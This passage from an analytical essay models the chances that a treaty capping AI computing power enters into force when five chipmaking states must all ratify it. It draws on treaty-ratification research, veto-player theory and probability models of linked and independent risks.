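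Henisz's broader index had a smaller effect, about 8 percent for a step of the same size. Haftel and Thompson estimate that roughly half of treaties would be in force after five years where political constraints were low, compared with a quarter where they were high. That gap is much wider than an 8 percent effect would suggest, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The discrepancy may arise because their model allows effects to change over time.

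Their other results are fairly encouraging for the chokepoint states. Treaties between allies entered into force faster, and the United States has formal alliances with the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Countries that had ratified most of their earlier treaties were also quicker. Japan had ratified all 15 of the investment treaties it had signed, while more than a third of Russia's 71 were not in force.

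The evidence from environmental treaties is more mixed. Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *Effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty ratification*, examined 220 treaties and about 160 countries between 1950 and 2000. They used logistic regression to model whether a country that had not yet ratified a treaty did so in a given year. Requiring legislative approval had no significant effect in general, and neither did requiring a simple majority. Requiring a supermajority had a significant effect, with a coefficient of −0.39, which means that the odds of ratification were about a third lower than in countries where the executive can ratify alone. This result was not due to the United States alone.

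The content of the treaty mattered too. Spilker and Koubi class a treaty as "hard" if it has at least two of three features: quantified targets, monitoring and enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes. Hard treaties had about 24 percent lower odds of ratification in a given year. A soft treaty in a country with a simple-majority rule had more than twice the predicted chance of ratification of a hard treaty in a country with a supermajority rule. A treaty that capped computing power and sent inspectors to data centres would be hard, and the American treaty route requires a supermajority. By this measure, ratification would be most difficult in the US Senate, and the ordinary votes needed in The Hague, Tokyo, Seoul or Taipei would matter much less.

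Haftel and Thompson found that ordinary votes slow a treaty down, whereas Spilker and Koubi found no clear effect on whether a country ratifies at all. The two results are compatible if parliaments often delay treaties that they eventually pass. The samples also differ, because both governments had signed every investment treaty, while the environmental data include countries that never signed. Spilker and Koubi had data on constitutional rules only for 2007 and applied them to earlier decades, although their result held when they left out the countries with the most recent regime changes.

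### Whose veto counts, and what they want

All these studies depend on identifying who the veto players are and what they want, and Ganghof argues that researchers often know neither with much confidence. A constitution usually shows whether a second chamber has a veto, but coalition parties are harder to classify. Tsebelis counts every party in a governing coalition, including those whose votes the government does not need. Other political scientists object that larger partners can and often do outvote such a party. In Japan, this disagreement determines whether Ishin counts as a veto player, since the Liberal Democrats could pass a treaty without it.

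A count of veto players can miss the courts. Tsebelis expects politicians to appoint judges who share their views, so that the court would add no constraint of its own. Ganghof replies that judges may share a politician's aims and still choose different policies, because the law limits them in other ways. In Germany, the parties and the Constitutional Court both accept that the state should tax different kinds of income equally, but the parties often want exceptions and the court may not allow them. Haftel and Thompson report that in the 1990s Colombia's Constitutional Court found an investment treaty with Spain unconstitutional, and Colombia did not ratify it.

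*Transnational veto players in conflict negotiations* (2026) uses "veto players" to describe groups that extend across borders and limit what a state can promise in peace talks. A chip company with factories in several of the five states might have a similar influence, even though it has no constitutional vote.

Preferences are harder still to measure. Tsebelis tested the theory on labour laws in European democracies and found that the most divided governments passed about one law fewer, on average, than single-party governments. Ganghof points out that the result is no longer statistically significant once four unusual governments are excluded. The data on party positions came mainly from experts' ratings on a general left-right scale. Ganghof suggests that if the test had failed, researchers would probably have blamed the scale, so the test could not really have refuted the theory. An AI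 treaty would be even harder to study, because most parties have never had to vote on limits to AI computing.

Preferences can also change quickly. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand cut theirs by about as much as Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives did in Britain. Ganghof attributes this to finance ministers everywhere changing their minds about what high tax rates would do to their economies. Parties within each country then moved closer together, and the number of veto players stopped mattering. A serious AI accident might have a similar effect on the five legislatures.

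Even a party that likes a treaty's content may vote against it, because the government would get the credit. Ganghof describes this with a "sacrifice ratio", which is the greatest distance from its ideal point at which a party will accept a policy, divided by the distance from its ideal point to the status quo. In Tsebelis's model the ratio is 1, because a party accepts any improvement on the status quo. An opposition party that expects to lose votes by helping the government may have a ratio well below 1, and a small coalition partner that wants to stay in office may have a ratio above 1.

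On the strictness scale, a party at 5 with a status quo of 2 accepts everything from 2 to 8 if its ratio is 1. If the ratio is 0.6, the party accepts only policies within 1.8 steps of its ideal point, between 3.2 and 6.8. Suppose another country's parliament is at 2.5 and accepts nothing above 3. Both want stricter controls than today's, but they would not both pass any treaty. Without electoral rivalry, which lowers the party's ratio, both would accept a treaty between 2 and 3.

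This is one reason the American count of senators may be too optimistic. Haftel and Thompson describe how Senate Republicans held up President Obama's New START treaty with Russia as part of a broad political strategy that had little to do with nuclear weapons. The Senate did approve the treaty in December 2010, by 71 votes to 26.

### Treaties that governments never sign

Ratification statistics are also hard to interpret because governments choose what to sign. If negotiators knew exactly which agreements each parliament would ratify, Putnam notes, they would never propose one that would be rejected. Every signed treaty would be ratified, and treaties with no chance of approval would be missing from the record. Ratification fails only because governments misjudge what their own parliament or a partner's will accept, or because positions change after the signature. Putnam uses the term involuntary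 defection for cases where a government breaks a promise because it can't get approval at home. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to ratify the change.

American officials told Haftel and Thompson that they begin talks on an investment treaty only if they expect both sides to ratify it. Russia signed an investment treaty with the United States in 1992 but had not ratified it almost twenty years later. A State Department official complained that "unspecified concerns" in the Russian parliament had been impossible to anticipate.

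This kind of selection probably makes domestic vetoes look weaker than they are. A government with a difficult parliament may sign only its safest treaties, most of which then pass. The studies would find a small effect, even though the parliament had kept many other treaties from being signed. Haftel and Thompson tried to correct for this with a second model that estimates signature and entry into force together, and the results were largely the same. But such corrections depend on assumptions about why governments sign, and no data exist on treaties that nobody proposed.

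Selection can also distort the figures in the other direction, because some leaders sign treaties for show. Brazil signed 14 investment treaties in the 1990s and ratified none of them. Haftel and Thompson report that one important motive was to move the domestic debate in favour of foreign investment. They add that a leader may sign a treaty among many states without intending to ratify it, expecting that enough others will also hold back. The leader then gets credit for signing and escapes blame when the treaty fails. A rule requiring five named states to ratify would make it harder to escape blame, at least for the last state yet to ratify.

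Governments often misjudge whether parliaments will ratify a treaty, even when only two parliaments are involved. At the end of 2005, more than 600 bilateral investment treaties, about a quarter of all those signed, were not in force. Some had been signed recently and were still awaiting ratification. But the treaties were fairly uniform, their subject seldom makes headlines, and negotiators had usually expected them to pass.

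## How fast does the chance of entry into force fall with each required state?

If treaties that need only two ratifications often stall, one that needs five should stall more often. The simplest estimate multiplies the states' chances together. Suppose each of five required states has an 80 percent chance of ratifying by some deadline, independently of the others. The chance that all five ratify in time is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The treaty would probably miss the deadline even though each state would probably meet it. The 80 percent figure is invented, since there is no treaty like this to measure.

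If each required state independently has an 80 percent chance of ratifying, the first lowers the treaty's chance of entry into force by 20 percentage points and the fifth by only 8, because each state removes a fifth of the chance that remained.

| Required states | 80% each | 90% each | 95% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | 64% | 81% | 90% |
| 3 | 51% | 73% | 86% |
| 4 | 41% | 66% | 81% |
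| 5 | 33% | 59% | 77% |
| 6 | 26% | 53% | 74% |

The last row shows the effect of adding Germany or China to the list. For an 80 percent chance that all five states ratify, each would need about a 95.6 percent chance of ratifying. Even a 50 percent chance that all five ratify would require 87 percent from each.

### Hurdles inside each state

An 80 percent chance of ratification is plausible even for a friendly government that has already signed, because the same multiplication applies inside each state. In the United States, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee can decline to act on a treaty, which then stays with the committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). If the committee reports the treaty, two-thirds of the senators present must vote for it, and the president must then deposit the instrument of ratification. If each of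 these three steps has a 95 percent chance of success, the chance of completing all three is 86 percent. Adding a fourth step at the same odds, the majority leader's decision to give the treaty floor time, lowers the chance to 81 percent, close to the 80 percent in the example.

If each of the five states had three such hurdles, the treaty would face 15, and its chance of entering into force would be 46 percent. Multiplying the chances is fairly safe within one state, provided that each figure is the chance of clearing a hurdle once the treaty has cleared the earlier ones. Multiplying across states assumes that their decisions are independent, which is much more doubtful because one event can influence several parliaments at once.

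Multiplying the chances also assumes that a refusal is final. But Danish voters rejected the European Union's Maastricht Treaty in June 1992 and approved it the following May, after Denmark had obtained exemptions. If the deadline left time for a second attempt, and every state that failed at first had an even chance of ratifying then, each state's chance would rise from 80 to 90 percent and the joint probability from 33 to 59 percent.

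### The weakest state

The chance that all five states ratify cannot be higher than the chance that the least likely one does. If four states are each at 95 percent and the fifth is at 40, the joint probability is 33 percent, the same as with five states at 80. But here, raising the joint probability depends mainly on the fifth state, because making the other four certain to ratify would increase it only to 40 percent.

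The next table uses a more mixed group of states, with invented ratification chances of 50, 70, 80, 90 and 90 percent, which multiply to 23 percent. Each row raises one state's chance by ten percentage points and leaves the others unchanged.

| State that gains ten points | Chance that all five ratify | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 60% | 27.2% | 4.5 |
| From 70% to 80% | 25.9% | 3.2 |
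| From 80% to 90% | 25.5% | 2.8 |
| From 90% to 100% | 25.2% | 2.5 |

The gain equals ten points multiplied by the joint chance of the other four states. For the weakest state, the other four have a joint chance of 45 percent. For a state at 90 percent they have only 25, because the weak state is among them. (Striking the weakest state off the list would raise the treaty's chance to that same 45 percent, at the price of letting it start without that state.)

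This favors working on the weakest state first, but only if a ten-point gain takes about the same effort in every state, which may not be true. From January 2027, when the new Senate has 56 Democrats and allied independents, a treaty will need 11 Republican votes, and those could be far harder to find than opposition votes in The Hague. If the effort that adds ten points in the 70 percent state adds only five in the 50 percent state, it raises the chance of entry into force more in the stronger state, by 3.2 points rather than 2.3. But the last few points in a state already at 90 percent are usually hard to gain too, because the remaining risk tends to be bad luck, such as a cabinet collapse or a scandal.

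### The wait for the last ratification

The chance of entry into force by a deadline depends on how long states have to ratify. The usual simple model assumes that the time each state takes follows an exponential distribution, so a state that has not yet ratified has the same chance of doing so in any month, however long it has already taken. With a mean of 12 months, that chance is about 8 percent a month.

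When five states have yet to ratify, any of them could be next, so the first ratification takes 12/5, or 2.4, months on average. The average wait then grows as fewer states remain, to 3 months for the second ratification, 4 for the third, 6 for the fourth and 12 for the last. The total is 12 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or about 27 months, and the wait for the last state makes up more than two-fifths of it.

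| Months after signature | One state has ratified | All five have ratified |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 63% | 10% |
| 24 | 86% | 48% |
| 36 | 95% | 77% |
| 48 | 98% | 91% |

In this model, each state has an 80 percent chance of having ratified after about 19 months, when the chance that all five have ratified is 33 percent, as in the running example. By month 38 the chance for all five would rise to 80 percent, even if no state became more willing to ratify. Adding states increases the average wait less than it reduces the chance of meeting a fixed deadline. A sixth state adds only two months to the average wait. Ten states would take 35 months on average, but if each had an 80 percent chance of ratifying by a fixed deadline, the chance that all ten would meet it would be just 11 percent.

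All of this assumes that every state eventually ratifies. If each had a 5 percent chance of never doing so, the treaty would have a 23 percent chance of never entering into force, and an average wait would no longer be meaningful.

Real ratifications are also slower than the example. Mazzega, in *Environmental ratification moves*, collected the dates for 51 environmental treaties. In nearly 2,500 cases, the time from signature to ratification had a mean of 3.84 years and a median of 2.66. The median is 69 percent of the mean, as in an exponential distribution. Mazzega describes the delays as closer to lognormal, with an early peak and a long tail, but this makes little difference to the average wait for the last ratification. If five waits are lognormal, with a 12-month mean and the same ratio of median to mean, the last ratification takes about 27 months on average, as before.

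The mean matters much more. At 3.84 years per state, the fifth ratification would come after almost nine years. That is probably too pessimistic for five rich governments that want the treaty, since the data cover states of every kind, including many with small foreign ministries. But the data leave out every signatory that never ratified, which biases the estimate the other way. Ratification times also vary widely between treaties. The median time from adoption to ratification was 328 days for the Paris Agreement and 4,812 days, more than 13 years, for the 1997 convention on international watercourses.

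Investment treaties give a middle estimate. Haftel and Thompson report that about half were in force within two years of signature. In an exponential model where both partners ratify independently and at the same average speed, that implies a mean of about 20 months for each state, and about 45 months for the last of five states to ratify. The model also predicts that 91 percent of investment treaties would be in force within five years. The actual share was roughly three-quarters, even excluding treaties signed too recently to tell. Some treaties evidently get stuck, so the longer a treaty has waited, the less likely it is to enter into force soon. The exponential model does not allow for this.

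### Elections, dissolutions and expired bills

The rate at which politicians ratify treaties varies over the electoral cycle. Nazarova (2022), in *Essays on International Environmental Agreements*, cites work by Cazals and Sauquet on when leaders ratify environmental treaties. Leaders in developed countries have reason to wait until after an election, because voters and firms may see the treaty as something like a new tax. Leaders in developing countries tend to ratify before an election, since membership can bring money or technology. The chokepoint states are all developed countries.

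An election can also wipe out work that a legislature has already done, and each of the five has its own rules on this.

- In the United States a treaty survives the end of a Congress, but the Senate resumes work "as if no proceedings had previously been had". A treaty that was waiting for a floor vote goes back to the committee, which must report it again. A congressional-executive agreement has less protection, because an ordinary bill dies with the Congress.
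- In South Korea, under Article 51 in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Constitution of the Republic of Korea*, pending bills lapse when the National Assembly's four-year term expires. The next expiry is in May 2028.
- Japan's prime minister can dissolve the lower house at almost any time, and an election must follow within 40 days, as *Dissolving the House of Representatives* explains. In January 2026 the dissolution came on the opening day of the ordinary session, for the first time in 60 years, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Lower House Dissolved for Feb. 8 Election*. It ended the session, and with it any pending business.
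- Taiwan's legislature sits from February through May and from September through December. The opposition majority voted this spring to extend its session to the end of July, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. One of the parties behind the extension complained that the government had still not submitted a trade agreement with the United States for review.
- Dutch bills survive an election, but after a cabinet falls the chambers can declare a subject controversial and leave it for the next one.

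South Korea's trade agreement with the United States ran into several of these problems. Ministers signed it on 30 June 2007, and the government sent it to the National Assembly that September (US-Korea Institute 2010). The Assembly's term ended on 29 May 2008 without a vote, which Na (2008), in *Cabinet to Submit US FTA Bill Again*, blamed on an opposition boycott and public anger over American beef imports. The government resubmitted the bill to the new Assembly. In December 2008, governing party members pushed it into committee while opposition members were shut out of the room. Seven of the excluded members went to the Constitutional Court. *Constitutional Court nods disputed Korea-US FTA bill* (Park 2010) reported that the court upheld the bill two years later, when the Assembly had still not voted on it. Although the agreement needed approval from only two countries, it took nearly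 five years after signature to enter into force, in March 2012.

The exponential model leaves out most of this. In that model, the expected remaining wait is the same however long a state has been working on approval, so a state that starts over loses only the weeks when parliament is closed. Suppose instead that approval has three stages averaging four months each, and that an election ten months after the start cancels unfinished work and halts business for four months. The chance of finishing before the election is then 46 percent, and the average wait rises from 12 months to about 17. These figures are also invented, but a model with stages is closer to how legislatures work.

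At the 27-month average, a treaty signed in June 2027 would receive its fifth ratification in the autumn of 2029. The four states that vote in 2028 would have held their elections by then, and governments that took no part in the negotiations might have to complete ratification.

### Where the inputs could come from

Past treaties provide a starting estimate of each state's chance of ratifying. According to *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026), 25 of the 143 states that signed the Arms Trade Treaty have not ratified it, and 21 of the 95 that signed the treaty banning nuclear weapons have not ratified that one. The next table converts these counts, and the share of investment treaties in force, into a ratification rate per state. Each investment treaty needs two ratifications, so the rate per state is the square root of the share in force.

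| Record | Rate per state | Chance for five such states |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty: 118 of 143 signatories have ratified | 83% | 38% |
| Nuclear ban treaty: 74 of 95 signatories have ratified | 78% | 29% |
| Investment treaties, 1959–2007: 2,030 of 2,595 in force | 88% | 54% |

The invented 80 percent falls between the two arms control figures, so it is not absurd. But none of these records comes from a treaty that closely resembles an AI treaty. They also count only states that signed, so the nuclear ban's record leaves out every nuclear-armed state. For a chokepoint state whose president may refuse to sign, the chance of ratification after signing has to be multiplied by the chance of a signature.

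Researchers also disagree about how far the content of a treaty changes these rates. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, working with a database of 128 arms control agreements at a two-day research event, found no significant link between the share of signatories that had not ratified and the treaty's verification or dispute rules. They concluded from case studies and earlier research, not from their own data, that domestic politics probably matters more. *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (2024) covers how long states took to join disarmament treaties between 1976 and 2020. States took longer when the treaty imposed strong obligations, and rivalry with another state slowed them further, but precise wording and a role for outside bodies were associated with faster ratification. A binding cap on computing power would impose strong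 obligations, so states would probably ratify it at lower rates than looser treaties.

Estimates for a single country are even less reliable than averages, because the samples are tiny. Japan ratified all 15 of its investment treaties in Haftel and Thompson's data, but a country with a true ratification rate of 82 percent would do the same about one time in twenty.

A single probability of ratification for the United States may not match any situation that could actually occur. If the treaty has a 70 percent chance under a willing president and a 2 percent chance under an unwilling one, and either is equally likely to be in office, the average is 36 percent, which is the wrong figure for planning under either president.

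Expert forecasts could use information that past treaties don't provide, such as seat counts, coalition agreements and party leaders' statements. Forecasters could also estimate each hurdle separately and revise their estimates as votes approach. But they have no draft text to judge, and even the negotiators of investment treaties often misjudged what parliaments would ratify. Small errors compound if they all run in the same direction. With each state at 75 percent instead of 80, the joint probability is 24 percent, and with each at 85 it is 44 percent. Few forecasters could tell 75, 80 and 85 percent apart for an unwritten treaty.

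## What if the domestic risks are linked?

If five states each have an 80 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all five ratify is 33 percent only if their decisions are independent. But the Dutch and South Korean parliaments might both react to the same AI accident, the same threat from Beijing or the same fall in chip sales. The chance that all five ratify could then be far from 33 percent, even if each state's own chance stayed at 80 percent.

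### How far the joint probability can move

Two limits hold whatever the connection between the states. Statisticians call them the Fréchet bounds, after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. The joint probability cannot exceed the smallest of the single chances, nor can it fall below the sum of the single chances minus (*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of states:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ joint probability ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

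The lower limit on the treaty's chance of entering into force comes from adding up the states' chances of refusing. If five states each have a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that refusals block the treaty is at most 50 percent, and it reaches 50 percent only if no two states ever refuse together.

| Chance of each of five states | Lowest joint probability | If independent | Highest joint probability |
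|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 95% | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| Four at 95%, one at 40% | 20% | 33% | 40% |

Salako (2025) calls the limits sharp in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, meaning that some pattern of dependence reaches each of them exactly. But the extreme patterns are odd. With each state 80 percent likely to accept, the joint probability is 0 only if exactly one state refuses in every possible future. It is 80 percent only if all five accept or refuse together.

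When every state is at 95 percent, the independent figure is only two points above the worst case, so linked risks could lower the treaty's chances only slightly but could raise them a good deal. At 80 percent, they could move the chances much further in either direction. When one weak state accounts for most of the risk, as in the table's last row, the links between states matter less.

Checking the states two at a time would not settle the treaty's chances. Suppose every pair is independent, so that one state's ratification leaves each other state's chance at 80 percent. Once the first state has ratified, the chance that the other four all ratify is at least 4 × 0.8 − 3, or 20 percent. The chance that all five ratify could therefore be as low as 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 percent. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) works out the general case. Pairwise independence raises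 Fréchet's lower limit, but in this example the limit is still only about half the chance that full independence would give.

### One shock that reaches all five

A common shock is an event that raises or lowers the chance of ratification in several states at once. The simplest model has two possible worlds, and the states decide independently within each. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the favourable world has a probability of 75 percent, and each state in it has a 95 percent chance of ratifying. In the unfavourable world, each state's chance is 35 percent.

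Each state's overall chance of ratifying is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80, the same as in the running example. But the chance that all five ratify is now 0.75 × 0.95⁵ + 0.25 × 0.35⁵ = 0.58. Nearly all of that comes from the favourable world, where the treaty has a 77 percent chance, compared with about 0.5 percent in the unfavourable world.

The probability that every state ratifies rises because refusals now tend to coincide, and one refusal is enough to block the treaty. If the states are independent, exactly one fails to ratify 41 percent of the time. With the common shock, this falls to 16 percent, but the chance that two or fewer states ratify rises from 6 to 19 percent, which also changes what a lower threshold could achieve. This effect differs from absorption, in which an extra veto player makes no difference because of its preferences.

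Banks use models with the same structure to estimate how many borrowers will default at once. Ansari and Lütkebohmert (2024), in *Robust Bernoulli mixture models for credit portfolio risk*, assume that each borrower's chance of default rises with a common factor, such as the state of the market, and that defaults are independent given the factor's value. They prove that if borrowers depend more strongly on the factor while their individual chances of default stay the same, the chance that any given group defaults together rises or stays the same.

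*Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022) defines the special case used here, in which every borrower has the same chance of default and that chance is random. The probability that five default together is then the average of the fifth power of that chance. The fifth power rises faster as the chance grows, so spreading the chance out around the same average always raises this probability. A small spread raises it very little, as the next table shows for a favourable world that always has a probability of 75 percent.

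| Chance per state, favourable / unfavourable world | All five ratify | Chance for the next state after one ratification |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 80% (no shock) | 33% | 80% |
| 85% / 65% | 36% | 81% |
| 90% / 50% | 45% | 84% |
| 95% / 35% | 58% | 88% |
| 100% / 20% | 75% | 95% |

The last column follows from Bayes's rule. In the 95/35 model, the chance that two particular states both ratify is 0.75 × 0.95² + 0.25 × 0.35², or about 0.71. Dividing by 0.80, the chance that the first ratifies, gives the second state's chance once the first has ratified, 0.88. The chance rises because the first ratification is evidence that the world is the favourable one, which becomes 89 percent likely instead of 75, and not because it influences the second country. After two ratifications the next state's chance is 92 percent, and after four it is 95.

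A refusal is much stronger evidence than a ratification. If the first state to decide refuses, the chance that the next one ratifies falls from 80 to 46 percent. Forecasters who updated only on ratifications would be badly overconfident.

The model also changes where effort is most useful. If the states are independent, making one of them certain to ratify raises the treaty's chance from 33 to 41 percent. In the 95/35 model, it raises the chance only from 58 to 61 percent, while making the favourable world ten points more likely would raise it to 66. Diplomats can sometimes improve the odds of a favourable world by choosing when to open the treaty for signature.

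Nobody knows how strong the shared factor would be, and research on credit risk is discouraging. Ansari and Lütkebohmert, drawing on earlier credit research, write that analysts can estimate single default probabilities reasonably well. The links between defaults are hard to estimate because defaults are rare, and small changes in those links can significantly alter the distribution of losses.

### Events that could move the states together

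American pressure is the most obvious shared factor. The MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, would give Washington 150 days to assess whether allied countries had adopted comparable limits on exporting and servicing chipmaking equipment, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). If an ally fell short, the US Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to that country's equipment. The test would presumably cover both Japan and the Netherlands, so the act would put two chokepoint states under the same pressure.

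The Dutch reaction suggests that the pressure would affect states differently. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", and the next day ten lawmakers submitted a motion asking the government to seek a public rejection from the European Commission. Chen (2026), in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten has since called the bill "extremely unwise". Both outlets belong to the Chinese state, which has an interest in showing a rift among allies, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reported the same Dutch objection. If Washington pushed for an AI treaty in this way, governments that rely on American military support might go along, while the Dutch cabinet might struggle to find the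 opposition votes it needs.

Chinese retaliation could also reach all five states at once. In October 2025 Beijing announced licensing rules for goods made anywhere in the world that contained small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and suspended them a month later. But China can also single out one country. That same October it blocked exports from the Chinese plant of Nexperia, a Dutch-based chipmaker, after the Dutch government had issued an order taking control of the company's main decisions. Carmakers in several countries ran short of parts, and in November the Dutch suspended the order. A government that wanted to stop a treaty that all five states must ratify could concentrate on the one with the weakest majority instead of threatening them all.

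A serious AI accident would probably come closest to a common shock. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and in September governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which entered into force in October. But that convention needed only three ratifications and mainly required states to share information. An AI accident might win support for a cap on computing power in all five legislatures, but the country whose company caused it could also become defensive.

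A slump in the chip industry is the easiest shock to observe. *Chip Stock Selloff Deepens in Asia, Extends to Europe and US* (McKeever, 2026) describes one on 15 October, when shares in SK hynix fell 11 percent, Samsung 9.5, ASML 6.5, Nvidia 2.6 and TSMC 2. Investors were worried about higher interest rates and the debt behind the AI boom. *Tech stocks slide as investors fret AI overspending* (Rao, 2026) reports that the decline had started earlier that week with South Korean shares. *Samsung, SK Hynix slide amid Nvidia financing worries, China competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported a similar fall in July.

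Share prices in four of the five states therefore react to the same news, though by very different amounts. The effect of a slump on votes is less clear. Legislators might refuse to restrict a struggling industry, or they might accept a cap on AI computing more readily once demand had fallen. A bad week on the stock market would probably cause neither response, especially as TSMC and ASML both reported strong results in the week of the October fall.

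### Links that push states apart

Some links work in the opposite direction, so that what makes one parliament more willing to ratify makes another less willing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a treaty has two equally likely versions. In one, three of the states each have a 95 percent chance of ratifying and the other two each have 65 percent. In the other, the first three have 65 percent and the other two have 95. Each state still has an 80 percent chance overall, but the joint probability is 31 percent, slightly less than the 33 percent for independent states. Opposed interests of this size lower the joint probability far less than a common shock of the same size can raise it.

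Competition between chip companies could produce this pattern, because limits on one country's firms can create business for another's. In 2023, when China was considering a ban on Micron's memory chips, American officials reportedly asked Seoul to keep Samsung and SK hynix from filling the gap. The Dutch government's objection to the MATCH Act is also partly about competition. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reported its argument that the bill would hurt European industry's competitive position. If negotiators tightened the treaty's limits on lithography machines and relaxed those on memory, the treaty would gain votes in Seoul and lose them in The Hague.

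Waiting is harder to classify. A parliament that wants reassurance will vote after the others, so their ratifications make its own more likely. An all-must-ratify rule ought to make this kind of waiting unnecessary. But a parliament may also wait because it expects to get more for its consent later, and then each ratification elsewhere gives it another reason to delay. If several parliaments do this at once, none of them ratifies by the deadline, and their delays coincide much as they would after a common shock.

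### Risks that stay in one country

Many of the events that could stop ratification in one state have nothing to do with the other four. On 3 June 2025, Geert Wilders's party left the Dutch coalition over asylum policy and the cabinet fell. On the same day, South Koreans elected a new president because the previous one had been removed for declaring martial law. Four months later, Japan's ruling party lost its coalition partner of 26 years, largely over political funding. All three events would have interrupted work on a treaty, but they had separate causes, so treaty supporters could have learned little from one about the next.

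Election dates are separate too, though four of them fall in 2028. A worldwide mood against governing parties would be a common shock, and the shared election year would expose four governments to it together. The calendar itself isn't a common shock, because everyone knows it in advance.

A second simple model combines shared and separate risks. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an event that stops all five states from ratifying, and that otherwise each state has an independent chance of about 89 percent of ratifying. Each state's overall chance is still 80 percent, and the chance that all five ratify is about 50 percent. So if roughly half the risk is shared, the treaty's chance is slightly more than halfway from the 33 percent of the independent model to the 58 percent of the two-world model.

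### Does one ratification lead to another?

Shared events can make ratifications cluster, but governments may also influence each other directly. Hugh-Jones, Milewicz and Ward (2016) argue that this influence begins before anyone ratifies. A domestic veto player often can't judge how serious an international problem is. If several well-informed countries publicly sign a treaty, they signal that the issue matters, which may persuade the veto player to approve. They modelled this as a signalling game and tested it on 126 environmental agreements, which were more likely to be ratified when the signatories included countries with high general knowledge or high knowledge of the issue.

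To see how the signal could work, suppose a senator thinks there is an even chance that uncontrolled AI training is dangerous. An expert country has an 80 percent chance of signing if it is dangerous and a 40 percent chance if it is not. After one such signature, the senator should put the chance of danger at 67 percent, and after two independent ones, at 80 percent. If the second country signed only because Washington insisted, its signature would add nothing. This is a reason to doubt that American pressure and persuasive signatures would work well together. The statistical result could also arise because knowledgeable countries sign better treaties, which parliaments prefer.

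A state's own signature also seems to matter. In Nazarova's data on 52 environmental treaties, states that had signed ratified at about one and a half times the rate of those that had not. In a model that lets the effect of signing change over time, the effect starts out larger and disappears after almost eight years. Here too, the difference may exist because the states that sign were keener from the start.

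*Latent influence networks in global environmental politics* (Campbell, Marrs and colleagues, 2019) is the most ambitious attempt to measure influence between states. Its data cover more than 30,000 state-treaty pairs, from treaties that were open to all countries between 1972 and 2000. *The power of one country to influence treaty ratification* (Mershon Center, 2019) gives the number of treaties as 198. For each pair and year, the model estimates whether the state ratified, given what other states had done with the same treaty and what the state itself had done with other treaties over a three-year period. It also includes the usual explanations, such as national income and democracy.

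The best-known result comes from a simulation of the UN climate convention, which the United States ratified in 1992. Russia's chance of ratifying by 2000 was 85 percent with the US ratification in the model and about 40 percent without it. The effect was mostly indirect, because the estimated direct link from the United States to Russia was weak or absent and the influence passed through other countries.

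Campbell and colleagues found that one state's ratification fairly rarely made another's more or less likely. States that encouraged each other's ratification tended to have economies of similar size, while discouragement tended to occur between states on the same continent, perhaps because neighbours compete or free-ride. These findings give mixed guidance for the chokepoint states, three of which are Asian neighbours. The neighbour effect might be weaker for a treaty that every chokepoint state must ratify, because no one can free-ride on it until all have joined.

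In a standard regression on the same data, "hard" treaties had lower ratification, but adding influence between states to the model also removed this effect. The obstacle that Spilker and Koubi found for demanding treaties may therefore partly reflect how states respond to each other. However, the method sets weak effects to exactly zero, so a zero doesn't prove that the effect is absent.

There are good reasons for caution about the numbers. The model fitted past ratifications far better than the standard regression did, but the claim about future ones is much weaker: it predicted them as well or better. One of its strongest positive links runs from Cape Verde to Botswana, and one of its strongest negative links from Kuwait to Tajikistan. About 186 states have more than 34,000 possible links between them, so some of the significant ones are probably due to chance. Marrs, Campbell and colleagues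 (2018), in *Inferring Influence Networks from Longitudinal Bipartite Relational Data*, explain that each estimated link is an average over the whole period. An average for 1972 to 2000 combines the Cold War with the years after it, when Russia's foreign policy was very different.

Other studies differ on whether earlier ratifications speed up or delay later ones. Nazarova measured the days between one ratification and the next. When earlier ratifiers made up ten more percentage points of the eligible countries' GDP, the next ratification came about 32 days later, and 61 days later in treaties with restricted membership, as free riding would predict. Close trade with earlier ratifiers brought the next ratification forward, again more strongly in the restricted treaties. Nazarova also reports a study of the Montreal Protocol by Wagner, in which each ratification encouraged others, and countries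 were more likely to join once their main trading partners had. The protocol's threatened trade ban gave countries an unusually good reason to follow their partners.

None of this work can fully separate influence from a common shock. In the two-world model, one ratification raises the estimated chance that the next state ratifies from 80 to 88 percent, although no state affects any other. That pattern could easily look like influence in a statistical model. Campbell and colleagues say that their results are correlations. Russia may have ratified the climate convention for reasons that also moved the United States, or because the Soviet Union had collapsed.

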